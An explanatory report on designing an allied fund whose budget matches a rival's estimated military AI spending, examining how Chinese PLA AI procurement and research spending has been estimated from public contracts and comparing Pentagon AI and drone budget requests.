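# Coalition Funds to Match a Rival State's Spending on Military AI

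## What a matching fund is and how its budget would be set

Several allied states would pay into a coalition matching fund for military AI, and its budget would rise or fall with a rival state's spending on the same technology. The rival is usually China. Its armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), buy AI for jobs such as analysing intelligence, predicting when equipment will break down and steering unmanned vehicles.

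A matching fund would combine a pooled fund with a matching rule, and only pooled funds are in operation. Several states pay into a pooled fund and spend the money through one body or under one set of rules. One example is the NATO Innovation Fund, which invests member states' money in technology companies and which Canada has just joined (Tucker, 2026, *Canada joins NATO innovation fund, promises ‘business as usual’ with US*). Some other pools are still only proposals, and officials use the word "pooled" loosely. When Britain floated $50 billion in pooled NATO money for long-range weapons in July 2026, Höller (2026), in *UK eyes $50 billion in pooled NATO funds for new long-range strike*, found few details and suspected that the project might only coordinate national weapons programmes. That would not be a pooled fund, because each state would still control its own money.

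A matching rule sets a budget as a fixed share of a rival's estimated spending. No government has adopted one for AI. The best-known similar rule is Britain's two-power standard of 1889, which counted ships rather than spending and tied the size of the Royal Navy to the strength of the next two largest fleets. In charity, "matching" means that one donor promises to equal what other donors give, which is a sum everyone can see. A coalition would have to estimate its rival's spending, because the rival would rather not publish it.

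### The formula and an example

The rule takes two lines of arithmetic.

Budget = matching rate × estimated rival spending

Member's contribution = member's agreed share × budget

The matching rate is the fraction of the rival's spending that the coalition wants to cover, and the members' shares add up to 100 percent. Members could set the shares by GDP, by defence budget, equally or by negotiation. Under any of these methods, a member may pay less than its share because the others will pay anyway, which economists call free riding. The formula doesn't determine what the matching rate should be. A low rate could be enough if the fund tops up national budgets, but it would have to be much higher if the fund replaced them.

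Suppose the coalition settles on 25 percent. For its estimate it takes $1.6 billion a year, the figure that Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy (2021), in *Harnessed Lightning*, derived from public PLA contracts as the least China's military probably spends on AI systems and equipment. The budget is then 0.25 × $1.6 billion, or $400 million. Suppose also that the United States, Japan, the United Kingdom, South Korea and Australia split the bill by GDP, using the International Monetary Fund's 2026 estimates at market exchange rates. (These five have no such agreement.)

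| Member | GDP, 2026 ($ trillion) | Share | Bill at an estimate of $1.6 billion | Bill at an estimate of $3.2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 32.64 | 71.6% | $286 million | $573 million |
| Japan | 4.34 | 9.5% | $38 million | $76 million |
| United Kingdom | 4.27 | 9.4% | $37 million | $75 million |
| South Korea | 2.25 | 4.9% | $20 million | $39 million |
| Australia | 2.11 | 4.6% | $19 million | $37 million |
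| Total | 45.61 | 100% | $400 million | $800 million |

If the estimate doubles, every member's bill doubles, whether the PLA really bought twice as much or analysts only revised their method. Each extra $1 billion in the estimate adds $250 million to the pool, of which the United States pays about $179 million and Australia about $12 million.

A change in membership, though, can affect the smaller members more than a change in the estimate. If the United States left and the other four still had to raise $400 million, Japan would owe $134 million instead of $38 million, and Australia $65 million instead of $19 million.

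### What the formula leaves open

To estimate the rival's spending as a single figure, the members would first have to agree on what to count, whose money to count, how to convert it into dollars and how much to allow for secret spending.

The $1.6 billion covers procurement, meaning the purchase of equipment and software. It leaves out research, which Fedasiuk and colleagues expect to receive more of the money while the technology is young. Earlier work at their institution, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, put Chinese defence-related AI research at no more than about $2.7 billion in 2018, and possibly much less. A 25 percent rate on that ceiling gives $675 million. Adding the two figures would not give a sound amount to match, because the first is a minimum drawn from 2020 contracts and the second is a maximum for 2018, so the $4.3 billion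 total is neither. For *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) went through thousands of PLA requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024, which are notices in which a buyer describes what it wants and invites bids. These newer documents can't replace the earlier figures because they show what the PLA wanted to buy, not what it spent.

Even within research, the total depends on what counts as AI. The Science & Technology Policy Institute, an American research centre that advises the federal government, repeated part of CSET's work on Chinese state research programmes. For one group of programmes, it examined about 50 percent more total spending than CSET had but found substantially less AI research, mainly because CSET had counted projects that claimed to fund AI. The institute instead used a definition that the US government applies to its own non-defence AI research,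 which at least treats both countries alike.

The choice between matching military spending and matching all state spending changes the budget much more. In 2018 an American general put China's AI spending at $70 billion. A news article that CSET excerpts on its website compares that with CSET's estimate of $2 billion to $8 billion for public AI investment. A fund set at 25 percent would be $17.5 billion using the general's figure and $500 million to $2 billion using CSET's.

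State investment funds also make the line hard to draw. China runs state-backed venture capital funds called "guidance funds", and CSET's *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending* says these may put at most a few billion dollars a year into private AI companies. It warns that this money is not research spending and that the published totals probably overstate it. Nover's *China announces a state-backed AI fund* describes a $138 billion fund for advanced technology, including AI. Spread evenly over the fund's 20-year life, that is about $7 billion a year. A coalition that counted all of it as AI spending would add about $1.7 billion to its own annual budget, four times the whole pool in the example, and would be partly matching investments in other technologies.

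Members would also need to choose whether to convert yuan into dollars at the market exchange rate or at purchasing power parity (PPP), which accounts for the same goods costing less in one country than in another. The choice can reverse a comparison. Höller (2026), in *Allies surpassed the US in military budget purchasing power last year*, reported a calculation by the Economist that America's treaty allies spent 111 percent of what the United States spent on defence in 2025, adjusted for purchasing power, but about $200 billion less in absolute terms.

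The usual PPP rate is probably the wrong one for military equipment. *Estimating China's Defense Spending* (Fravel, Gilboy and Heginbotham, 2024) explains that an economy-wide PPP rate reflects the price of things like food, clothing and concrete, which cost less where wages are low. Advanced chips and aircraft engines trade at world prices, and a Chinese buyer may pay more than that because of tariffs, sanctions and the cost of mastering an unfamiliar technology. In the World Bank's 2017 price survey, the economy-wide rate was 4.2 yuan to the dollar and the rate for machinery and equipment was 9.3, compared with a market rate of 6.8.

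The same PLA purchases look larger in dollars when the exchange rate has fewer yuan to the dollar. At the 2017 market rate, $1.6 billion is about 10.9 billion yuan. Converting those yuan at the economy-wide PPP rate raises the estimate to $2.6 billion and the coalition's budget to about $650 million, while the equipment rate lowers the estimate to $1.2 billion and the budget to about $290 million.

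An AI budget pays for both chips and engineers, so neither rate fits all of it. Converting each part at its own rate would be better, but the rate for labour is disputed. A 2019 study by the economist Peter Robertson put it at 1.2 yuan to the dollar for Chinese defence workers. Fravel and colleagues compared sergeants' pay in the two armies and got 2.7, which makes the Chinese advantage less than half as large.

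Purchasing power parity (PPP) also affects how the members divide the bill. If the five states in the example measured their own GDP at PPP, Japan's bill would rise from $38 million to $58 million and South Korea's from $20 million to $29 million, while the American bill would fall from $286 million to $259 million.

The last choice is between a floor and a best estimate. A floor is the least a state can be spending, assuming it hides some of the rest. Members can defend a floor with documents, which helps a lot when five parliaments have to approve the money. But a fund tied to a floor falls short of its intended rate by an unknown amount, and it can shrink when the rival becomes more secretive. If the PLA classified more of its AI contracts, AI would make up a smaller part of the public record, and the estimate and the allied budget could fall in a year when Chinese purchases rose.

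A best estimate is meant to include hidden spending, and analysts' figures vary widely. China's official defence budget for 2024 is $232 billion. Fravel and colleagues estimate $471 billion, and a US senator has spoken of about $700 billion. Fravel and colleagues object mainly that the highest figures include categories for China that are left out for the United States. They make the same objection to a bill introduced in Congress in June 2023, whose draft would have counted "military-civil fusion", China's policy of drawing on civilian industry for military ends, without counting anything comparable on the American side. Under a matching rule, a drafting choice like this would determine how much the members pay.

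### Whether anyone has proposed a rate

No published proposal for a pooled military AI fund appears to state a matching rate, so the 25 percent in the example is only an illustration.

The closest thing to a stated matching rate comes from a US proposal for national, not coalition, spending. In November 2019 Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic leader in the US Senate, announced a draft plan to spend $100 billion on AI over five years through universities, companies and defence agencies. Axios' *A $100 billion proposal to boost U.S. AI funding* (2019) quotes him as saying, "We will do better dollar for dollar than the Chinese government". This reads more like a boast that American money would achieve more per dollar than a promise to match China's spending, because Schumer went on to say that China was outspending the United States "three, four, five to one" and that, if this continued, the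 United States would fall behind in five or ten years and regret it.

The $100 billion also doesn't appear to come from a formula. Axios put federal spending on non-defence AI at roughly $1 billion a year. If that was Schumer's baseline, his ratios imply that China was spending $3 billion to $5 billion a year. His plan would have averaged $20 billion a year, four to seven times the Chinese figure. Axios also noted that totals for Chinese government spending were hard to find.

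Allied documents are vaguer still. When NATO announced its fund in 2021, with a goal of about $1 billion, its secretary-general, Jens Stoltenberg, justified it by citing "authoritarian regimes racing to develop new technologies", according to the article that CSET excerpts. The announcement didn't tie the $1 billion to any ratio of those regimes' spending. CSET's report on a "toolbox" for military AI cooperation argues that the United States cannot meet the Chinese challenge without its allies. It treats pooled resources as one form of cooperation among several, alongside joint testing, data sharing and common standards, and mostly recommends that the Pentagon make better use of agreements it already has. The case for matching remains a general argument for spending enough to keep up.

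### The reasons given for matching

Five reasons recur in arguments that allies should base the size of their effort on the size of a rival's. Many of the writers who give these reasons do not have a formula in mind.

- Keeping parity. A state that outspends its opponents for long enough will end up with better forces, so the allies should not let the gap open. Schumer's warning about being outspent was an argument of this kind.
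- Imposing costs. Allied spending may push the rival to spend more in reply, or to spend badly. Washington already pursues a related aim through diplomacy: by pressing countries to choose sides on AI, The Jerusalem Post reported in August 2026, it hopes to starve China of resources.
- Sharing the burden. A pool spreads over several treasuries a cost that one state would otherwise carry, and Barrie (2026), in *U.S. and Allied Burden Sharing*, finds that America's allies are already spending more on defence, though she expects the next stage to depend on joint industrial capacity as well as budgets.
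- Holding third-country markets. Governments that buy Chinese AI may come to depend on it, so the allies should help them buy something else. A Senate bill that Reuters described in May 2026 would create a $500 million fund to help allied governments buy American technology.
- Reaching a decisive technology first. If the most capable AI will shift the balance of power, a lead matters more than the price of getting it. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, write that democracies have "a narrow window to pull ahead" in the data centres that such AI needs. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers a joint project of the United States, its allies and private companies, which could cost hundreds of billions of dollars or more and might gain a clear lead over a Chinese state project.

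## Estimating Chinese military AI purchases from public contracts

The $1.6 billion in the worked example comes from purchasing notices that the PLA and China's state-owned arms makers published in 2020. No later study appears to have replaced it as an estimate of the Chinese military's yearly spending on AI purchases. Fedasiuk and colleagues worked out what share of public contracts involved AI and applied that share to China's equipment budget, rather than adding up contract prices. The estimate's accuracy therefore depends on how well a few hundred small contracts represent everything the PLA buys.

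### From 66,207 notices to $1.6 billion

The researchers started with 66,207 notices, published between 30 March and 1 December 2020. Many, like requests for proposals, show only demand. Another 21,086 show that the buyer had awarded a contract for equipment, including software and electronic parts. Of those awards, 18,354 were public. The goods ranged from toilet seats and ball bearings to complete CH-4 combat drones.

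The researchers searched the contract names for 14 keywords to find the AI contracts. Some were narrow, such as the Chinese terms for "artificial intelligence" and "computer vision". Others were very broad, such as "automatic", "unmanned", "prediction" and "learning". The search found 523 contracts. "Learning" had picked up military education as well as machine learning, and "automatic" had picked up factory tools, so the researchers checked the list by hand and removed 180. That left 343 contracts, or 1.87 percent of the 18,354, which they round to 1.9.

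Their endnotes give the rest of the calculation:

$209 billion official defence budget × 41 percent for equipment = about $86 billion

$86 billion × 1.9 percent = about $1.6 billion

The $209 billion is the budget for 2021. The 41 percent is from 2017, the last year for which they had a breakdown.

The $1.6 billion estimate does not use contract prices. Only 205 of the 343 notices included a price, ranging from $1,300 for an alarm system to $3 million for a platform that manages drone data, and these totaled about $49 million. (An endnote gives the total as 3.5 billion yuan, which must be a slip for roughly 350 million, because the 205 contracts averaged 1.7 million yuan.) If the other 138 contracts cost as much on average, and the PLA bought at the same pace in the four months outside the collection, public AI contracts would total about $120 million a year. The estimate is 13 times as much,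 and the difference is an inference about purchases that do not appear in the public notices.

CSET has put the raw contract data on GitHub, so anyone can recount the 343 contracts, but people outside China cannot check the larger part of the estimate this way.

### Which way each step pushes the result

Counting contracts instead of money is the weakest step, because a $1,300 alarm counts as much as a complete combat drone. The estimate is too high if AI contracts tend to be smaller than other contracts, since AI's share of the money would then be below 1.9 percent, and too low if they tend to be larger. The AI contracts averaged about $240,000, but the direction of the error is unknown without a matching average for the other contracts.

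Another problem is that the method takes a share from minor, mostly off-the-shelf purchases and assumes that it holds for the whole $86 billion, which also pays for major weapons such as warships, aircraft and missiles. Fedasiuk and colleagues call the contracts "noticeably small" and think the PLA's largest programmes are probably secret or missing from the collection.

The $1.6 billion estimate for 2020 is not strictly a floor, because it relies on extrapolation. The amount that the documents prove is closer to $49 million. A coalition that presented $1.6 billion as a documented figure would also have to defend the extrapolation.

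The broad definition of AI raises the estimate. The researchers counted most equipment described as "intelligent" in a notice, including off-the-shelf drones, weather monitoring and power distribution. One of the most expensive contracts, at $1.1 million, was for an automatic high-altitude imaging system from a firm that makes weather radar. Vehicles account for 121 of the 343 contracts, and the researchers found it hard to tell remotely piloted aircraft from autonomous ones. Most analyses of American military spending count autonomy separately from AI. Excluding vehicles would lower the Chinese estimate by about a third, to $1.0 billion.

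Searching by name has the opposite effect when a contract includes AI but its title doesn't mention it. The researchers added looser keywords partly to reduce such misses. Titles also reveal little about the product. When the researchers had Elicit, an AI research assistant, sort the contracts by military use, its labels matched theirs only half the time, rising to 62 percent after they reviewed the disagreements and ran it again. Those labels don't affect the count of 343.

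The choice of buyers may affect the estimate more than the definition does, and it probably lowers it. The PLA's five service branches made 3,726 of the 18,354 public awards. State-owned arms makers, regional commands, research institutes and military academies made the other 14,628. AI accounts for 5.0 percent of the service branches' awards and about 1.1 percent of the rest. State arms makers buy parts, such as ball bearings, for weapons that the PLA will pay for later, so the 1.9 percent share across all awards partly reflects what Chinese arms factories buy from their suppliers. Applying the service branches' 5.0 percent to the same equipment budget gives $4.3 billion.

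It isn't clear which share is better. The service branches buy equipment for military operations, which the estimate is supposed to measure. But they posted only a fifth of the awards, and their shares range from 3.9 percent for the Strategic Support Force, which then handled space, cyber and electronic warfare, to 8.5 percent for the Ground Force.

About a quarter of the 66,207 notices were confidential or secret, and the 343 contracts include none of them. Leaving them out removes ordinary contracts along with AI ones, so it lowers the estimated AI share only if AI is more common among the secret contracts. The researchers expect the most expensive AI projects to be there, so the omission probably does lower the estimate, by an amount that nobody can calculate from public records. About 12 percent of award notices were marked confidential or secret, compared with more than half of the notices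 that state a requirement, which describe what the PLA lacks.

The 41 percent equipment share is old, but updating it would barely change the estimate. *What Does China Really Spend on its Military?*, a running analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, gives equipment's share of the 2024 budget as 42.4 percent, which would add less than $100 million.

The budget figure has two faults, one that raises the estimate and one that lowers it. The researchers applied the 2021 budget to contracts from 2020, but the budget rose by 6.8 percent between those years, according to China Daily's *China proposes 7% increase in defense budget for 2026*. Correcting for this lowers the estimate to about $1.5 billion. The official budget also omits several large categories of military spending. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which tries to include them, put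 Chinese military spending in 2020 at $252 billion. Using its total raises the estimate to $1.9 billion, assuming that equipment makes up the same share of the unpublished spending. If much of that spending goes to paramilitary police or pensions, the correction is too large.

The table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Assumption changed | Estimate |
|---|---|
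| None (as published) | $1.6 billion |
| AI contracts are worth half as much as the average contract | $0.8 billion |
| Vehicles do not count as AI | $1.0 billion |
| Budget for 2020 instead of 2021 | $1.5 billion |
| Equipment share of 42.4 percent | $1.7 billion |
| SIPRI's total for 2020 instead of the official budget | $1.9 billion |
| All 523 keyword matches count as AI | $2.4 billion |
| Only awards by the five service branches count | $4.3 billion |

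The row on contract value is hypothetical because the true ratio is unknown. The other rows use figures from the public record, and they alone range from $1.0 billion to $4.3 billion. Most of that range comes from choices about what counts as AI and whose contracts to include, so better budget data would narrow it very little.

### What the newer studies add

A later CSET study, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), examined a much larger set of 2,857 AI-related award notices from January 2023 to December 2024. The 2,090 notices that list prices total $535.5 million, or about $256,000 each, close to the 2020 average.

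They sorted the notices differently, using a far longer list of keywords, including "virtual reality" and "Internet of Things", and then having an OpenAI language model check each notice against a written definition. A person decided when the keyword and model results differed. The definition covers any award that "may involve" developing or deploying AI, as well as data collection and hardware that could run AI. It excludes only medical systems.

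The notices suggest that purchases grew. Some contracts from January to April 2023 are missing, so the fair comparison is May to December 2023 against the same months of 2024. The number of awards rose 20 percent, from 1,039 to 1,249 (the study reports 16 percent), and their value rose 12.5 percent, from $162.8 million to $183.2 million.

A comparison with 2020 is much less reliable. The earlier collection held $49 million of priced AI contracts over eight months, and the 2024 figure is nearly four times as high. Some of the increase is probably real, but the newer definition covers more kinds of product. The PLA itself also posted most of the newer notices, while state firms and institutes posted most of the 2020 awards. Nobody has rerun the old keywords on the new notices, or the new definition on the old ones, to find out how much of the increase is growth.

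McFaul and colleagues don't offer a new yearly total. They describe their notices as a small fraction of the procurement documents that China's military published in those two years, and warn against treating the notices as representative. To update the 1.9 percent, an analyst would need a count of all awards from the same period, sorted under the same rules.

Their work on suppliers suggests where some of the missing money goes. Companies bid for small public contracts partly because winning one can lead to invitation-only tenders or single-bidder contracts, which outsiders don't see. State arms makers also remain shielded from competition for major weapons. Public notices therefore show the PLA's dealings with small and new suppliers better than its largest purchases.

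Probasco and colleagues also found no major weapons systems among more than 9,000 requests for proposals. Most requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which the researchers take as a sign of experiments and prototypes. They didn't estimate spending. They also chose not to count the requests by technique or military task, because many gave too little detail and others covered several at once. The collections from 2023 and 2024 contain more than three requests for every award notice, but this ratio isn't a reliable measure of how many requests failed, because the award collection has a four-month gap and the PLA may not publish every award.

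CSET researchers McFaul and Bresnick studied later notices in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* and report hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. In May 2025, for example, a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which American export controls cover. They acknowledge that their documents can't show how widely the PLA uses such chips.

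They also describe requests for systems built on models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Such models make it harder to measure effort by spending. DeepSeek's models are free to download, and private money paid for their training. A military that adopts one pays for computers and for fitting the model to its needs, but not for most of what the model can do, so its AI could improve a great deal while its recorded AI purchases barely changed.

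### Whether China has restricted access to its notices

Any such estimate depends on the PLA continuing to publish its purchase requests. Probasco and colleagues report that the requests they studied are no longer accessible online, which is partly why they don't cite individual documents. They don't explain why the requests disappeared. The requests may have been hidden deliberately, or buyers may take them down once their deadlines pass.

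New notices kept appearing after the period they studied, and McFaul and Bresnick quote several from 2025. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, from October 2025, describes dozens of procurement documents for tools based on DeepSeek's models, all from the previous six months on a platform the PLA runs. Reuters also looked at PLA tenders but couldn't verify all the ones Jamestown had seen. Researchers have trouble checking each other's counts when notices are hard to retrieve again.

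There are other signs of caution in Beijing. In March 2024 the PLA barred a tendering agency from its work. The agency had forwarded information by email and WeChat while buying for the Strategic Support Force, and had kept confidential documents on unprotected computers, according to the South China Morning Post's *China’s military disqualifies procurement company for ‘serious risks’ of leaked secrets*. California Insider has reported that several Chinese government websites block visitors from abroad, but the ministries it names are civilian, such as Civil Affairs and Natural Resources.

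These reports suggest that China is handling procurement information more tightly, not that it has closed military tenders generally. A coalition that relied on the notices would need to copy them as they appeared, since it might not find them later. Because Beijing controls the record, it could also shrink allied budgets by concealing purchases or inflate them by advertising projects it had no plan to fund.

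### The 2021 method applied to the 2026 budget

None of the newer studies gives a total, so the only way to update the $1.6 billion estimate is to put newer budget figures into the old formula. The result illustrates how the method behaves and is not a finding about what China spends.

China's official defence budget for 2026 is 1.9096 trillion yuan, or $276.8 billion, according to AFP's *China raises defence budget by 7% for 2026* (2026). The low case applies the 1.9 percent share from 2020 to that figure. The Pentagon said in 2025 that China's real military spending may be 32 to 63 percent above the official budget, as CSIS reports. The high case adds 63 percent to the budget to allow for this hidden spending, and replaces the 1.9 percent share with the 5.0 percent share for the service branches.

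| Step | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Defence budget, 2026 | $276.8 billion | $451.2 billion |
| Equipment share | 42.4% | 42.4% |
| Equipment spending | $117.4 billion | $191.3 billion |
| AI share of contracts, 2020 | 1.9% | 5.0% |
| Spending on AI purchases | $2.2 billion | $9.6 billion |
| Coalition budget at a 25 percent matching rate | $550 million | $2.4 billion |

Under the cost-sharing in the earlier example, Australia would owe about $25 million in the low case and $111 million in the high case, though both cases use the same contracts and method.

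The estimate depends more on the AI share than on the size of the budget. Raising only the budget lifts the low case to $3.6 billion, while raising only the AI share lifts it to $5.9 billion. This weakens the estimate, because the AI share is also the oldest input. Both figures for the share come from eight months of 2020, before armies or anyone else used large language models widely. The share today may well be higher than 1.9 percent, but no published count shows how much higher.

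The two cases aren't outer limits either, since leaving out vehicles, as in the earlier test, lowers the low case to about $1.4 billion. The 63 percent is at the upper end of what analysts suggest. SIPRI's figure for 2025 is 36 percent above the official budget, and that of the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a research institute in London, is 38 percent above it.

Exchange rates add a smaller distortion. China's budget grew by 7 percent in yuan between 2025 and 2026, but the dollar figures that CSIS and AFP give for the two years differ by about 12 percent because the yuan rose against the dollar. A rule that matched spending at market exchange rates would have required the allies to contribute more because of that rise.

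### The estimate of Chinese AI research

Purchases are only part of the spending, and less public information is available on research. CSET's estimate of research spending dates from December 2019 and covers only 2018. Like the later study of contracts, it calculates AI's share in public data and applies that share to a larger total.

China's Ministry of Finance reported 832.7 billion yuan ($120.7 billion) of government spending on science and technology that year but did not list AI separately, so CSET looked for programmes that publish descriptions of their projects. For basic research, it used grants from the National Natural Science Foundation of China. A keyword search of $3.8 billion in grants found that 3.1 percent of the money went to AI. The foundation's own figures for its main programme put the share at 1.2 percent, or 3.2 percent with automation included. CSET settled on a range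 of 1 to 3 percent.

For applied research and development, CSET used the National Key R&D Programs, which fund work on practical problems chosen by the government. It read 40 calls for proposals, covering 594 sub-projects. Under a strict definition, 22 of these concerned AI and accounted for about 3 percent of the money. Including robotics and "smart" infrastructure raised the count to 85 and the share to about 13 percent, which CSET lowered to 10 percent because so much of this larger group was likely to be hardware. Applying the 3 and 10 percent shares to the ministry's totals gave $1.7 billion to $5.7 billion for civilian AI research.

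No military programme publishes such descriptions, so the defence estimate needed more guesswork:

- The ministry's report left 308.8 billion yuan ($44.8 billion) of science spending unexplained. CSET treated all of it as possibly military, though it thought this highly unlikely.
- It assumed that about 60 percent of the money paid for research and development. That ratio came from an earlier study of Chinese spending in 2011.
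- It assumed that AI received between 1 and 10 percent of this research money, roughly as in civilian programmes.

CSET's estimate was $300 million to $2.7 billion, which it rated as "very low certainty". Later writers quote the upper figure as a ceiling, but it holds only if AI made up no more than a tenth of Chinese defence research, and CSET had no military data to confirm that.

CSET also asked readers not to cite the separate parts of its estimate on their own. Fedasiuk and colleagues nevertheless compared its $2.7 billion figure for research with their own $1.6 billion figure for purchases, and considered what would follow if the PLA's yearly AI spending lay between the two. No better figures were available, but research and purchases are different kinds of spending, so estimates of them can't be two ends of one range. Some of the same spending could also appear in both estimates, because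 some of the 343 "equipment" contracts paid for research, including a project on intelligent robotics for the Rocket Force.

The broadest finding deserves the most trust. CSET estimated that China's government spent $2.0 billion to $8.4 billion on civilian and defence AI research in 2018, and was fairly confident that the total was not in the tens of billions. Reaching such a sum from the public data would have required much more extreme assumptions.

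US Air Force general VeraLinn Jamieson said in 2018 that total spending on AI systems in China had been $12 billion in 2017 and would reach at least $70 billion by 2020. Her method isn't public, and she did not say that the spending was by the government or for research. Commentators later compared her $70 billion forecast with the Pentagon's research budget as if it were government research spending.

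CSET made a similar estimate for guidance funds. It found 48 that might invest in AI, with combined targets of $628 billion. Chinese guidance funds as a whole had raised no more than a third of their targets, which reduces the total to about $209 billion. A fast-moving fund invests a fifth of its capital in a year, which leaves about $40 billion. CSET then assumed that these funds favoured AI twice as heavily as the research programmes did. The result was $2 billion to $8 billion for 2018, or at most about 1 percent of the announced targets. CSET treated this as an upper bound and suspected it was too high.

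These figures are eight years old and describe a period when AI was a much smaller industry. They still show how far an announced total can shrink, but a fund set up today could not use them to estimate current spending.

### Russia

There appears to be no public estimate of Russian military AI spending comparable to these. The method used for China needs a large set of readable award notices, a figure for equipment spending and some idea of what the notices leave out. Russia has published much less detail about its budget since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The well-known claims about Chinese spending have no Russian counterpart either. The article about Jamieson's speech that CSET quotes gives dollar figures for China, but its only comment on Russia is that Moscow wants to run ambitious AI experiments while Beijing already has the means.

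Captured drones can show which chips and software Russia is using, but not what it paid to develop them or how many more it has ordered. A coalition that wanted to match Russia's spending on military AI would have to rely on secret intelligence that most members of parliament could not inspect, or assume, without contracts as evidence, what share of Russia's total military spending goes to AI.

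## What the United States and its allies already spend on military AI

The United States publishes far more than China about its military AI spending, but the figures for US spending vary even more widely than those for China's. Contracts suggest that federal agencies commit about $3 billion a year to AI, probably mostly for defence. The Pentagon's 2027 budget request includes more than $100 billion for AI, drones and counter-drone weapons. Much of that money would cover several years, and Congress has not approved it.

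### Why $90 billion in contracts is not annual spending

The closest American counterpart to the Chinese contract studies is *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026), published by the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington. It found 1,743 new federal contracts from September 2023 to March 2026 with "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in their descriptions. Of these, 1,319 were defence contracts.

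The defence contracts have a potential value of $90.7 billion, or 98.9 percent of the total for all agencies. Potential value is the most the government could pay if it used every option and placed every order the contracts allow. The obligated value, or money already committed, is $7.2 billion across all agencies, about 8 percent of their total potential value.

The $90.7 billion covers contracts from a 31-month period, some of which could run for years more. Most of it is for contracts that price each order separately, so their potential value is a ceiling on future orders that the government may never reach. The $7.2 billion actually committed averages about $2.8 billion a year over the 31 months, which is a better guide to spending. Defence probably accounts for most of that, though its share of the committed money could be lower than its share of the ceilings.

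Spending has clearly grown. Agencies obligated $675 million in the previous batch of contracts, which covered about 20 months from January 2022, and the monthly average has since risen roughly sevenfold. The growth in the number of defence contracts is less certain, because Denford and colleagues count 657 defence contracts in the earlier batch but only 489 contracts in total.

Like the Chinese keyword searches, this search misses AI contracts that don't use the term and counts the full value of any large computing contract that mentions it once.

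### What the Pentagon has requested

The Pentagon's budget requests are much larger than its contracts, and a lot of the money is for drones. For fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025, it asked for $13.4 billion for what the Department of Defense's *Defense Budget Overview* (2025) calls "autonomous and remotely operated systems". This category is broader than AI, since it includes drones that a person flies from the ground. Defense Daily's *DoD Says Budget Request Includes $13 Billion For Autonomy And Related Systems* lists $9.4 billion for aircraft, $1.7 billion for surface vessels, $734 million for underwater systems and $210 million for ground systems, which together make up about 90 percent of the request.

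No earlier total exists for comparison. A defence official quoted in DefenseScoop's *Billions for new uncrewed systems and drone-killing tech* said that 2026 was the first year the Pentagon had given autonomy its own budget section. Sherman (2025), in *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request*, found that the money was still spread across the budget that year.

The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the Pentagon office that oversees drone development, received $225.9 million in 2026, and the Pentagon requested up to $54.6 billion for it for fiscal 2027, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026).

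That is an increase of about 240 times, but it exaggerates the growth in drone spending. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request brings "all unmanned efforts" under coordinated oversight for the first time, including training and maintenance. A fairer comparison uses the category from the year before. The Department of War's *Overview* (2026), published under the Pentagon's new name, requests $54.0 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems, four times the $13.4 billion for 2026. Of this, $39.2 billion is a one-off investment meant to last several years. The remaining $14.8 billion is only about 10 percent more than the 2026 request. (If the 2026 figure also included one-off money, the regular part grew faster than that.)

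The drone group would have five years to spend its money, with an option to spend it in two, according to the Association of Defense Communities' *Proposed Budget Provides $54 Billion to Drone Development* (2026). The $54.6 billion comes to about $11 billion a year over five years, or $27 billion a year over two.

Little of it would pay for AI in the narrow sense. Almost all of the group's request appears to be a $53.6 billion programme called Drone Dominance, which the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) divides into five parts:

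- $16.9 billion to buy unmanned vehicles
- $14.4 billion for defence against enemy drones
- $13.5 billion for logistics, including leased sites and thousands of container platforms
- $4.5 billion for the software and controls that let drones work together
- $4.3 billion for personnel, exercises and upkeep

The Pentagon separately requested $58.5 billion for AI and for the networks that connect commanders, sensors and weapons. Computing infrastructure would get $46.0 billion of this, mostly so the government can own its AI computers instead of buying processors piecemeal. Another $6.8 billion would put AI into existing equipment and office work, $2.3 billion would fund the command systems Maven Smart System and Joint Fires Network, and $2.2 billion would pay for AI research.

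### What Congress has approved

All of the $53.6 billion for drones and the $46.0 billion for computing depends on a reconciliation bill, a budget measure that can pass the Senate by a simple majority. The Pentagon's request assumes that Congress will pass one with $350 billion for defence.

That now looks unlikely. Mike Rogers, the Republican who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, said a bill of that size was "not going to happen" (Newsroom America, *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill*, 2026). Chris Coons, the leading Democrat on the Senate's defence appropriations subcommittee, thinks Congress is out of time for reconciliation (Beinart, *Coons*, 23 November 2026). The regular 2027 defence budget was also still unsettled.

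The Senate's draft of that budget gives the drone group far less than the Pentagon wanted. The Senate Appropriations Committee's summary, *Defense, 2027*, lists $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems. That includes an additional $3 billion for the group, about 5 percent of the Pentagon's request for it. The computing programme would start from nothing. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request* lists a procurement line for it, probably part of the $46.0 billion, with no money enacted in 2026.

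### How far behind the allies are

There appears to be no published total for allied spending on military AI. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a conference in Washington in September 2026 that America's NATO allies and the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) "don't have the resources that we do." He said they also lacked American experience and scale, and that his office was helping them avoid mistakes the Pentagon had made.

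The best available benchmark is rough. The Next Web's *Pentagon AI chief says US allies lack the resources to keep pace* (2026) puts the Pentagon's contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI at about $800 million and says that no European defence ministry has an AI budget on that scale. It doesn't give the ministries' budgets, so the $800 million is at most an upper limit for each of them. Its only European figure is the €450 million that the German company Helsing raised, which is weak evidence of what governments spend.

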